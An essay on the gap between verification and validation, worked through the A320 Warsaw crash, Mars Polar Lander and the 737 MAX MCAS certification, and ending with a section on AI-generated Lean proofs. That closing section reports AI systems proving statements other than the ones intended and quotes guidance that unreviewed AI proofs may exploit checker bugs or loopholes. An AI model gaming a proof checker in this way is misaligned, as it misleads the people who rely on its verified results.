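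Measures that support the first claim can weaken the second. Requiring weight on both legs makes it less likely that one faulty sensor will release a reverser in the air, but it also lets one lightly loaded leg block the reversers on the ground. The designers had good reason to worry more about a release in the air, which can destroy an aircraft at any height, than about blocked reversers, which only lengthen the landing roll. Most landings leave plenty of runway to spare.

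Textbooks usually simplify the case to a single false assumption about the wheels. In van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, the assumption is that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. Letier's *Requirements Errors*, a textbook chapter, uses a similar version but adds that the real logic also checked the shock absorbers. The simplification matters for repairing the design because, according to the commission, the reversers didn't depend on wheel speed. Better information about the wheels would have helped them only indirectly, by releasing the spoilers sooner, which would have put more weight on the landing gear.

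*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives a similar example from the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light was wired to show whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, but the operators took it to show the valve's position.

### Pilots, weather and design

The commission named the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions" as the cause. The pilots had switched off the weather radar, which could have shown them the front. A cockpit display showed the tailwind, and they discussed the changing wind but didn't act on it. They never worked out whether the runway was long enough for their speed. The commission thought that after touching down so far along the runway, they should have taken off again, which was still possible. It also thought the instructor had given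 the other captain too much freedom.

The weather service made their task harder. The tower's wind data were out of date, and the recorded airport information forecast no significant change.

The commission said that the aircraft's design and a gap in Lufthansa's manual had both affected the crew's actions. The manual allowed extra speed in windshear but didn't explain how to calculate the longer landing distance. The pilots had also misjudged the touchdown. The right wheels hit hard enough to convince them that both main legs were down, so they expected the brakes to work.

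Some readers of the report put most of the blame on the design instead, because it kept the brakes from working when the pilots applied them. Leyman tested this view by changing one condition at a time in a model of the landing. Under the actual conditions, the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop. It would have stopped in 2,745 metres, just short of the runway's end, if the spoilers and brakes had worked without delay, and in 2,700 metres if the pilots had kept their extra speed down to 20 knots. Either change would have prevented the crash, so the model gives no reason to treat only one as the real cause. Leyman concludes that trying to single out one cause isn't worthwhile.

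His strongest evidence against the design is its small speed margin. He calculated that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal landing speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots in windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left only 3, and gusts in those conditions can easily change the airspeed by 5. Flight 2904 was 29 knots too fast, which neither manual permitted, but a crew that followed Lufthansa's manual exactly could have come close to the same failure.

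The commission was right that these pilots could have avoided the accident, but the false assumption was already in the design and would have remained there even if they had flown perfectly.

### What changed afterwards

The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers, and to consider allowing more reverse thrust in an emergency. It asked Lufthansa to add landing distances for windshear approaches to its manual. It asked Polish authorities to improve their weather reporting and to add the embankment to the airport's published description.

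Leyman learned of two changes through informal contacts. Lufthansa temporarily recommended landing with less than full flap in extreme weather, because fully extended flaps generate a lot of lift close to the ground. Airbus introduced new logic that removes part of the lift immediately on touchdown but leaves enough for the pilots to abandon the landing safely. Losing some lift puts more weight on the landing gear, which allows the other braking systems to deploy. In 2010, Airbus was still explaining to pilots in its magazine *Safety First* how the A320's spoiler logic had changed.

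An override would have solved the problem at Warsaw, but it would also have allowed a pilot to deploy a reverser in the air by mistake. A mistake with partial spoilers is less dangerous. Sensing the ground remains difficult. In a later incident, an Airbus crew abandoned a landing after selecting reverse thrust. The computer for one engine had classified the aircraft as airborne, so it did not command that engine's reverser to close.

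### Which checks could have exposed it

More verification wouldn't have helped here either. If a tester had fed the sensor readings from Warsaw into the control system, the spoilers and reversers would have stayed shut for nine seconds, and the tester would have recorded a pass because the specification called for it.

The cheapest useful check was to question the assumption on paper. Jackson recommends writing down what engineers believe about the environment and discussing it with people who know that environment well. Van Lamsweerde describes a more systematic method called obstacle analysis, which he developed with Letier. For the A320 it might have gone like this:

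1. Deny the assumption: the aircraft is rolling along the runway, but the sensors don't indicate it.
2. Ask how that could happen. The wheels aren't turning, and at least one leg is carrying too little weight.
3. Ask what could cause each of those. Standing water or worn tyres could stop the wheels from turning. High speed, or a pilot holding one wing up in a crosswind, could keep the weight off a leg.
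4. Judge how likely and how serious these causes are, and change the specification if necessary.

A few engineers and an experienced pilot could do this in days. The fourth step is the hard part. Standing water, extra speed and a raised wing each look manageable alone, but a single storm can produce all three. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore wrongly suggest that they almost never occur together. Van Lamsweerde notes that engineers have few tools for handling requirements that involve probabilities.

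The next check was a calculation comparing lift with the 6.3-tonne threshold. Leyman did it from outside the company, using the accident report and some values he estimated from experience. Airbus had better data and could have found the 23-knot limit before the first A320 flew. But the limit means little until someone compares it with the speeds airlines tell their pilots to fly, so Airbus would also have had to read its customers' manuals.

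Flight tests would have cost far more and might have missed the problem. On a level landing on a dry runway, both sets of wheels would spin up and release the spoilers, even at high speed. Reproducing the Warsaw landing would have meant touching down on a flooded runway with nearly twice the permitted tailwind, which would be too dangerous to attempt. A simulator would avoid the danger, but it would have shown the delay only if its programmers had accurately modelled aquaplaning and the load on each landing gear leg.

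Airlines also had evidence from ordinary flights, because the A320 carried a recorder whose data they could download after every flight to monitor how well their crews were flying. An analyst could have used those data to look for landings on which the spoilers extended unusually long after the first wheel touched down. The aircraft that crashed had made 6,721 flights, and A320s had been carrying passengers for five years.

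## Mars Polar Lander and a requirement lost on the way down

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft on 3 December 1999. Its engineers had written a system requirement that could have protected it, but one sentence of that requirement never reached the software specification. As a result, the software probably shut down the landing engines 40 metres above the surface of Mars, though nobody can be certain because the lander sent no data during its descent. This error differs from the A320's, where the designers wrote a false assumption into the specification itself.

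Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the lander, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project for NASA. The lander was to spend 90 days near the Martian south pole, studying the climate and heating soil samples to identify the gases they released. Before entering the atmosphere, it turned its antenna away from Earth, and its signal stopped as expected. The signal should have resumed 24 minutes after landing, but controllers never heard from the lander again. They kept sending commands into February 2000 because Stanford University had reported a faint signal, which turned out to come from the university's own receiver. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) presents the findings of the Special Review Board that JPL appointed to investigate.

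### The planned landing

Baalke (1999), in *The Mars Polar Lander and the Deep Space 2 microprobes*, gave the timetable for the descent:

| Seconds before touchdown | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 142 km | 6,900 m/s | The lander enters the atmosphere. |
| 130 | 9.0 km | 496 m/s | The parachute opens. |
| 123 | 8.0 km | 286 m/s | The heat shield drops away. |
| 90 | not given | not given | The three legs swing out. |
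| 43 | 1.6 km | 78 m/s | The lander leaves its parachute and begins its powered descent. |
| 11 | 40 m | 13 m/s | The radar switches off. |
| 7 | 12 m | 2.4 m/s | The lander begins to descend at a constant speed. |
| 0 | 0 m | 2.4 m/s | The legs touch the ground and the engines stop. |

According to the board, the legs deployed at about 1,500 metres, lower than this timetable implies. In both accounts, the lander is still hanging from its parachute when the legs deploy, and it takes more than another minute to reach 40 metres.

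Once the radar was off, the lander had only gyroscopes and accelerometers to guide it. NASA's *Entry, Descent and Landing* describes how sensors in the footpads detected touchdown and triggered the engine shutdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact, or their thrust could tip the lander over, so the software shut them down as soon as one leg registered contact, without waiting for the other two.

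### How a false signal could stop the engines

Each leg had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the foot touched the ground. The jolt of a leg swinging into place could produce the same voltage for a few hundredths of a second. JPL's board reconstructed what the software would then have done:

1. The software reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds. If a sensor indicates contact twice in a row as its leg deploys, the software sets a flag for that leg to "true", meaning that it has touched down.
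2. The leg settles and the sensor correctly indicates no contact. The flag stays "true", because no line of code resets it.
3. At 40 metres, the software looks for broken sensors. Any sensor that indicates contact at this height must be faulty, so the software would ignore it. This sensor now indicates no contact and passes.
4. The software is now free to stop the engines. It finds a healthy sensor and a flag set to "true", and stops them at once.

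The lander would have fallen the remaining 40 metres, starting at 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so the lander would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second. That is nine times the planned speed, and the lander could not have survived the impact.

A false signal from a single leg could set the flag if it lasted long enough to cover two readings. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds never would, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those lengths, the result depended on when the readings fell, so a signal of 16 milliseconds would set the flag about six times in ten. Engineers later deployed the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, twice in a cold vacuum chamber. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second, so each test produced one signal long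 enough to be certain to stop the engines.

A sensor that had failed and indicated contact all the time would have done no harm, because the check at 40 metres would have caught it. Engineers had tested that case and gained some confidence in the design, because the software ignored the bad sensor and shut down the engines at the right moment.

The fix was a single line of code that resets the flag to "false" before each new pair of readings is compared. The 2001 lander's software included this line.

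### The missing sentence

The system requirements for the touchdown sensors came from a change that the project made in September 1996. Engineers then derived the software requirements from them, one step down the left side of the V. In paraphrase, the two sets compare as follows:

| System requirement | Software requirement |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry so that the load on the processor stays constant. | Read all three sensors 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing. |
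| Do not use the sensor data until the lander is 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40). | *None* |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore any that appears to have failed. | On enabling touchdown detection, mark a sensor as bad if it indicates contact twice in a row. |
| Treat two readings in a row from one sensor as touchdown. | Generate the landing event after two readings in a row from any good sensor. |

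The missing sentence stated that use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface". Without it, the software requirements do not specify when the two readings must occur. A sensor that indicates contact twice at 1,500 metres and passes the health check at 40 metres meets the last requirement in the table as written.

Part of the intention survived. Another software requirement called for the program to check the touchdown state whether the landing event was enabled or disabled, and the finished code never stopped the engines above 40 metres. But the code recorded signs of a landing during the descent and acted on them later.

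The system requirement was also weak because it didn't say that its height limit was meant to protect the lander from failed sensors and brief false signals. A programmer who had received the full sentence might still have taken "use" to mean "act on" and written the same code. The board thought that a test of the sentence could have caught the fault, but this is true only if the test continued until the simulated lander reached 40 metres. A tester who sent a false signal at 1,500 metres and saw the engines keep running might have recorded a pass and stopped before then. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) stresses this deeper omission: neither the software specification nor the test plans required anyone to verify that the lander was immune to transient signals.

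The instruction to start reading the sensors early was also sensible, because sudden changes in the processor's load had caused problems on earlier missions. But the instruction was safe only together with the sentence that went missing.

### The tests that came close

The software could pass its unit tests because they verify the written software requirements, which did not include the height limit. The limit was also missing from the list of requirements for system testing, so nobody tested it there either.

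Other people on the project had seen the false signals in a leg deployment test on 16 June 1997. At a review meeting on 30 June, engineers went through the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there and nobody mentioned the signals. JPL's board suspected that the mechanical engineers hadn't passed on their test results in time. It added that a systems engineer who did hear of the results might have assumed that the height limit had already dealt with the problem.

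The best chance to catch the problem came on 4 June 1998, when technicians deployed the legs on the actual spacecraft with the flight software running. The software registered nothing, even when the technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, which it should have detected. They traced the fault to an error in the wiring drawing, rewired the sensors and pushed on the footpads again, and this time the software detected a touchdown. The project did not repeat the leg deployment. The second push showed that the new wiring worked, but because the sensors had been in effect disconnected during the deployment, the test had not shown how the software responded to a moving leg.

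The project was short of money and time. According to NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), the lander and its companion, Mars Climate Orbiter, together cost about $190 million to develop, slightly less than the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission alone. The assessment team judged the project underfunded by at least 30%. Many developers worked 60 hours a week, and a few worked 80. JPL's board blamed these conditions for a breakdown in communication between groups. That fits what happened with the leg tests, but it doesn't prove that a better-funded project would have repeated the deployment.

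After Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in September 1999, JPL had one more opportunity to catch the problem when it asked more than 50 senior experts to work out how the coming landing might fail. Their list included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software's design and testing satisfied them. They issued their report on 1 December, two days before the landing.

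The flaw was discovered by accident during a test run on the 2001 lander. An engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, noticed the mistake and let go. To his surprise, the engines later shut down before the simulated landing.

### How certain the cause is

JPL's board called premature engine shutdown the most probable cause of the loss. It considered 33 possible failures, dismissed 2 as implausible and found that the evidence counted against another 24. The remaining seven were plausible, a label that the board did not intend as an estimate of probability. Besides the engine shutdown, they were:

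- ground conditions that exceeded the design limits of the lander and of two small probes that travelled with it;
- a landing site that the lander alone could not survive, for example because of a steep slope or a large rock;
- loss of control because engineers had simplified the lander's motion too much in their models;
- loss of control because propellant had moved between the tanks and shifted the centre of mass;
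- damage to the heat shield from a micrometeoroid;
- the parachute or its casing coming down on top of the lander.

Some of these look unlikely. JPL's board put the chance of fatal micrometeoroid damage at most at about 1%, and the chance of the parachute draping over the lander below 1%. A depression with dangerous slopes covered 5% to 10% of the target area. The two control problems are harder to dismiss, because the project had relied on analysis where it lacked adequate tests.

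The two Deep Space 2 probes were due to separate from the spacecraft before the lander reached the atmosphere, and controllers never heard from them either. A fault in the lander's engines can't explain their loss, which is a reason for caution about blaming the engines for the lander's. A single cause, such as a failure to separate, would account for all three losses. But the separation circuits had passed their tests, and NASA's assessment team concluded that the probes had been too poorly tested to launch, so it would not be surprising if they had failed for an unrelated reason.

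If the lander reached its powered descent in working order, the software almost certainly stopped the engines too early. Harwood, reporting for CBS News, quoted an official who said that "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have gotten us." The requirement was missing and the code was wrong even if something else caused the loss.

### Verification failure or validation failure

One can call this a verification failure, because the project had a written, approved system requirement that the lander should not use its touchdown sensors above 40 metres, and the lander used them. *IVOIRE Deliverable 1.1* (2022), a research report on validating software models, defines verification as ensuring consistency between specification, design and implementation. Software requirements that omit part of a system requirement are inconsistent with it in this sense, and an engineer can establish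 that without asking what anyone needs.

The software team's specification was the list of software requirements. The program could meet all of them and still destroy the lander, which is the gap between verification and validation. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025), a paper on misunderstandings about requirements, describes how the design of one system sometimes serves as the definition of another. The design of a car's brakes, for example, defines what the braking software has to do. The lander's software requirements were likewise meant to carry out its system requirements. Comparing the two is validation of derived requirements, and nobody did it well enough to notice that a sentence was missing from the software requirements. Instructions can also change when one AI agent hands part of a task to another.

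*Functional requirements decomposition in set-based design* (2022) gives the condition that such a comparison should establish. The requirements on the parts must be compatible and must together "refine" the higher-level requirement, which roughly means that whatever satisfies them also satisfies it. A single counterexample refutes this. If a sensor indicates contact at 1,500 metres and then stops, and the engines shut down at 40 metres, the sequence satisfies the software requirements but violates the system requirement. In the notation used for the fire door, W, S ⊢ R would hold only if W included the domain assumption that the sensors never indicate contact before landing, which the leg test of June 1997 had already shown to be false.

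The right label therefore depends on whose document one starts from:

| Point of view | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Software team** | The software requirements | The software passes verification, but its requirements fail validation against their source. |
| **Systems engineers** | The system requirements | The lander fails verification. |
| **Scientists waiting for data** | A working laboratory on Mars | The lander fails validation. |

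The sentence missing from Mars Polar Lander's lower-level requirements was present one level up, so checking against the higher-level requirements would have changed the result. The same check would not have changed it at Warsaw, because the false assumption was in the aircraft's own specification.

The label people choose affects which remedy they favor. Those who see a verification failure will want to repeat the leg deployment test with the right wiring, which requires a nearly finished spacecraft. Those who see a failure to validate requirements will want someone to compare two short lists before any programming starts. This comparison takes much less work and would have found the omission, but it would not have caught a programmer who misread "use". *Verification and Validation Issues in Systems of Systems* (2013) recommends validating requirements at several levels and then validating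 the finished system.

The decision to leave out descent telemetry also looks more reasonable for the project than for NASA's wider program. The project had a rule against spending money on anything that did not directly help the lander reach the surface safely, and omitting a transmitter for the descent followed that rule. But NASA planned to send more landers, and their engineers needed to know why this one had failed. JPL's board called the omission "a defensible project decision, but an indefensible programmatic one".

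## The Boeing 737 MAX and untested assumptions about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused an automatic function called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. MCAS did what its specification called for, but the design relied on a false assumption, as it had on flight 2904. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted activation and counter it within seconds, but it had not tested this with the other alarms that the same false reading would set off.

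Two reviews from autumn 2019 examined how the function had been approved. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* came from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, collects the findings of specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Both teams relied on preliminary accident reports but had access to Boeing's safety documents.

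### What MCAS was for

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings stall, or lose much of their lift. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors. It was also meant to help the MAX meet the FAA's handling requirements at high speed, which the aircraft might not have met otherwise.

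MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots tilt the stabilizer with switches on the control wheel to "trim" the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the control column. The original version of MCAS worked as follows:

1. It became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed.
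2. It tilted the stabilizer to bring the nose down.
3. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, it returned the stabilizer to its earlier position.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS tilted the stabilizer again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore activate MCAS repeatedly.

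### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when approaching a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to cover this. The stabilizer has less effect at lower speeds, so it had to move further. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the limit for one activation had risen from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Flight recorder data support the higher figure. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, and the first activations on the two accident flights lasted 10 and 9 seconds, which gives 2.7 and 2.4 degrees.

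Boeing only partly updated its safety documents to reflect this change. Revision C of the software requirements covered the high-speed version, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

| Document or analysis | What happened when MCAS was extended to low speeds |
|---|---|
| **Hazard classification** | Pilots reassessed it in a motion simulator and left it unchanged. |
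| **System safety assessment** | Boeing did not update it beyond Revision C. |
| **Analysis of single and multiple failures** | It covered Revision C, and Boeing did not extend it to the low speeds. |
| **Certification plans** | Boeing did not add the low-speed function. |
| **Draft manual for pilots** | Boeing removed the description of MCAS at about this time. |

Boeing judged that high speed was still the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the safety assessment. This argument had some basis, because one degree of stabilizer movement has more effect at high speed. But the low-speed version could move the stabilizer about four times as far, which made the pilots' reaction more important. A single activation of the earlier version would have stopped at 0.6 degrees even if the pilots did nothing.

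### The four-second assumption

Boeing told the NTSB that when it assesses flight control hazards on any of its models, it assumes that pilots will readily recognize an unwanted input and can counter it with normal use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumes that they will immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and follow the emergency procedures they have memorized.

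These assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, and the one about immediate trimming came from the agency's flight test guide. The time limit also came from flight testing. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before correcting a malfunction they are testing, often for one second to represent recognition and three more to represent reaction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat this delay as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome easily.

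The reviewers found no studies that supported the four seconds. The three-second reaction time dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA experiment, working airline pilots took substantially longer to recognize and respond to abnormal events, even events they expected. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming and how to correct it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none.

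The assumption determined how serious Boeing considered an unwanted activation to be, and therefore how reliable the system had to be. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance that accompanies a 2024 rule, sets out how probable a failure may be at each level of severity. These probabilities have not changed since the 1970s.

| Classification | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
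|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| **Major** | Significantly more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | About 1 in 100,000 |
| **Hazardous** | So much work that the crew may not perform their tasks reliably | About 1 in 10 million |
| **Catastrophic** | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it |

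Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. That classification allowed about one such activation per 100,000 flight hours, which a fleet of 350 aircraft flying eight hours a day each accumulates in about five weeks. That rate is acceptable only if practically every crew copes. A "catastrophic" classification would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could cause the failure.

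Boeing rated an MCAS failure in less common flight conditions as hazardous, which meant its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. Boeing met this limit partly by multiplying the probability of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions. The failure itself could then be as likely as 1 in 10,000. The reviewers objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure was intended for choosing flight tests.

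### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing did have pilots assess an unwanted MCAS activation in an engineering simulator. Engineers made the stabilizer move at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier.

But the engineers moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating a false angle-of-attack reading. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to assess the pilots' response regardless of the cause. On a real flight, however, a false high reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The aircraft also uses angle of attack to correct its airspeed and altitude measurements, so the two pilots' instruments show different values and further alerts appear. The accident crews had to work out which of several warnings to deal with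 first, while the pilots in the simulator faced one problem with one obvious procedure.

For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing's analysis of combined failures considered only the worst case, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives false readings. Boeing had already rated that case as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis did not examine a single false reading, which appears less severe but is more likely.

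Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because pilots would return the aircraft to trim after each. But if each activation moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and pilots reverse only 1.5, four activations leave it 4 degrees out of position.

### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted for takeoff, and MCAS activated once the flaps were up. The crew briefly extended the flaps, and after they retracted them, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots trimmed the nose back up each time, but they did not fully counter the last few activations. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

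Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several activations, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and switched off the electric trim with two cutout switches. The captain switched it on again, the problem returned, and he switched it off for the rest of the flight. They continued to their destination, using the trim wheel to trim by hand.

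On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, 59 degrees more than the right. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS activation. After the second, the crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The trim wheel becomes harder to turn by hand as speed increases, which may be why they later turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again five seconds after their last trim input, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

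In the notation used for the fire door, the parts of the argument were:

- **R:** a false activation of MCAS does not cause the pilots to lose control.
- **S:** MCAS tilts the stabilizer when the sensor reading is high, stops when the pilots use their trim switches, and may start again five seconds later.
- **W:** pilots recognize an unwanted activation within about four seconds, return the aircraft to trim every time, and switch off the electric trim if it continues.

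As at Warsaw, the system would have passed a test that replayed the recorded sensor readings, because S requires the nose-down commands. Boeing also verified that the supporting systems met the reliability requirements for a "major" hazard, but those requirements were too lenient because W was false.

### How the division of work hid the assumption

Boeing had agreed to follow ARP4754A, the earlier edition of the aviation guidelines, in which "validation" means checking that requirements are correct and complete. That check should have included the assumptions about how pilots would respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing recorded such assumptions in internal "coordination sheets", separately from its requirements database. An engineer who changed a requirement in the database would not have seen the assumptions it depended on, and nothing prompted anyone to reconsider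 them.

The rules for updating an existing aircraft made this worse because they direct attention to what has changed and what the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors fell into neither group, since they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them. But MCAS relied on their readings. On the older aircraft, a false reading produced misleading warnings, while on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to move the stabilizer. Boeing carried over its old assumptions about how crews would handle a false reading without validating them for the sensors combined with MCAS. After a design change, engineers therefore have to recheck their assumptions about the parts that stayed the same, which the change may have made false.

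The FAA was poorly placed to notice the untested assumptions. It received a summary of the hazard assessment, without the coordination sheets, too late to influence the design. The description of MCAS was spread over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf, including work on the MCAS safety documents that it had at first kept for itself. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organization that handled these approvals. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and was responsible for five families of Boeing aircraft.

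A separate FAA board decided what training pilots would need. It didn't know enough about MCAS to judge, partly because the description had been removed from the draft manual. The safety engineers relied on trained crews, but the people responsible for training didn't know what the engineers expected those crews to do. Each group could reasonably assume that another had considered the pilots' role.

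The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though they did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise. This is a judgement about what might have happened, but it is plausible, since even a brief description of the whole function would have included its dependence on a single sensor.

### Pilots, maintenance and design

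Some accounts put more weight on the crews and maintenance. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight survived the same fault, so recovery was possible. The Ethiopian crew had an additional warning, because in November 2018 the FAA had ordered airlines to add instructions for this failure to the flight manual, including one to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS, and the US and French investigators objected that it paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

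Maintenance contributed to the Lion Air crash. Indonesia's final report found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. After the previous flight, its captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but the NTSB's account of that conversation does not mention the repeated trimming.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the agency had not analyzed the pilots' actions in its recommendation report. It had compared them with Boeing's assumptions, and none of the three crews had responded as assumed, including the one that landed safely. The sensor's miscalibration explains the source of one false reading, but not why a single false reading was enough to endanger the aircraft. Better flying or a better repair might have prevented either accident, but Boeing's classification depended on nearly every crew responding correctly, so the actions of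 exceptional pilots could not have justified it.

### The redesign and the new rules

The FAA (2021) treated the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues. The new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now activates only once per high angle-of-attack event, and it can't move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the column alone. These changes make the aircraft much less dependent on how quickly a crew responds. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

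In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA's *N 8110.120* lists what this covers, including any handling quality that meets the regulations only with the help of added software. That item closely describes the original purpose of MCAS. According to Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, the law also requires the airline pilots who take part in training evaluations to have "varying levels of experience". Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* dates the resulting policy to 27 December 2021. These evaluations can show that pilots need more training, but they may come too late to change a hazard classification.

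The FAA certified the larger MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, which started deadlines for safety upgrades to US-registered aircraft, as EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026) reported. The upgrades, which Congress specified in 2022, include an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Silencing the warning would remove one of the distractions that the accident crews faced.

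The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the underlying rule for all large airliners. The accompanying guidance, AC 25.1309-1B, tells manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognize a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. Manufacturers must also consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all, and they should not use pilot action as a substitute for good design. This addresses much of what went wrong with MCAS. However, manufacturers may consult specialists to determine how pilots will respond, and the guidance says only that complex cases "may need to be confirmed" by tests. If the warnings seem recognizable and the workload is not excessive, manufacturers can still assume in their analysis that the pilots will act successfully.

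Manufacturers also have to decide which pilots to test. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry group, included pilot response time among the main topics of its review of the accidents (GAMA, 2023). GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (December 2025) notes that official guidance calls for representative pilots but gives no detailed criteria for choosing them. The paper's voluntary recommendations are to consider pilots' experience, training, language and previous aircraft, and to involve representative pilots while the design can still change.

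A suitable test of MCAS would have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, given them a false sensor reading at takeoff without warning, and measured how long they took to respond. Boeing already had the simulator. A few slow crews would have been enough to disprove the four-second assumption. Proving it would have been much harder, because even if one crew in seven were unable to cope, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all 20 crews in a test would succeed. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so a test of this kind can't show that pilots are reliable enough to make up for MCAS's dependence on a single sensor.

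## AI proofs that solved a different problem from the one intended

A simulator test with 20 airline crews leaves some doubt about how other crews would perform. A mathematical proof covers every case, and a computer can check each step, so proof is the strongest form of verification. But a proof establishes only what its theorem states. Since late 2025, AI systems have correctly proved dozens of statements that differed from the problems people meant to pose.

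Most of these cases come from the work of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left more than a thousand problems scattered through his papers. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. The text of each problem is the specification, and the need is to settle the question Erdős had in mind, which he can no longer clarify.

### What a proof checker guarantees

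Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. A user writes a formal statement of a theorem and then a proof. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. Most projects build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proofs.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks, each stricter than the one before. It classes unreviewed AI proofs as "malicious", meaning they may exploit bugs or loopholes.

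| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| **Blue tick marks in the editor** | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem. |
| **List of axioms** | Nothing that the theorem depends on is unfinished or uses an extra axiom that somebody slipped in. |
| **lean4checker** | The stored proofs pass the kernel a second time, which catches some bugs and some ways of bypassing it. |
| **Comparator** | The proof passes in an isolated environment, and its statement matches a trusted copy. |

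All four rely on the assumption that the formal statement means what its author intended. Even when Comparator is used, the manual lists human error in the trusted statement as a remaining risk, along with flaws in Lean's logic and in the checking software. The kernel cannot test this assumption, which is part of W in the notation used for the fire door.

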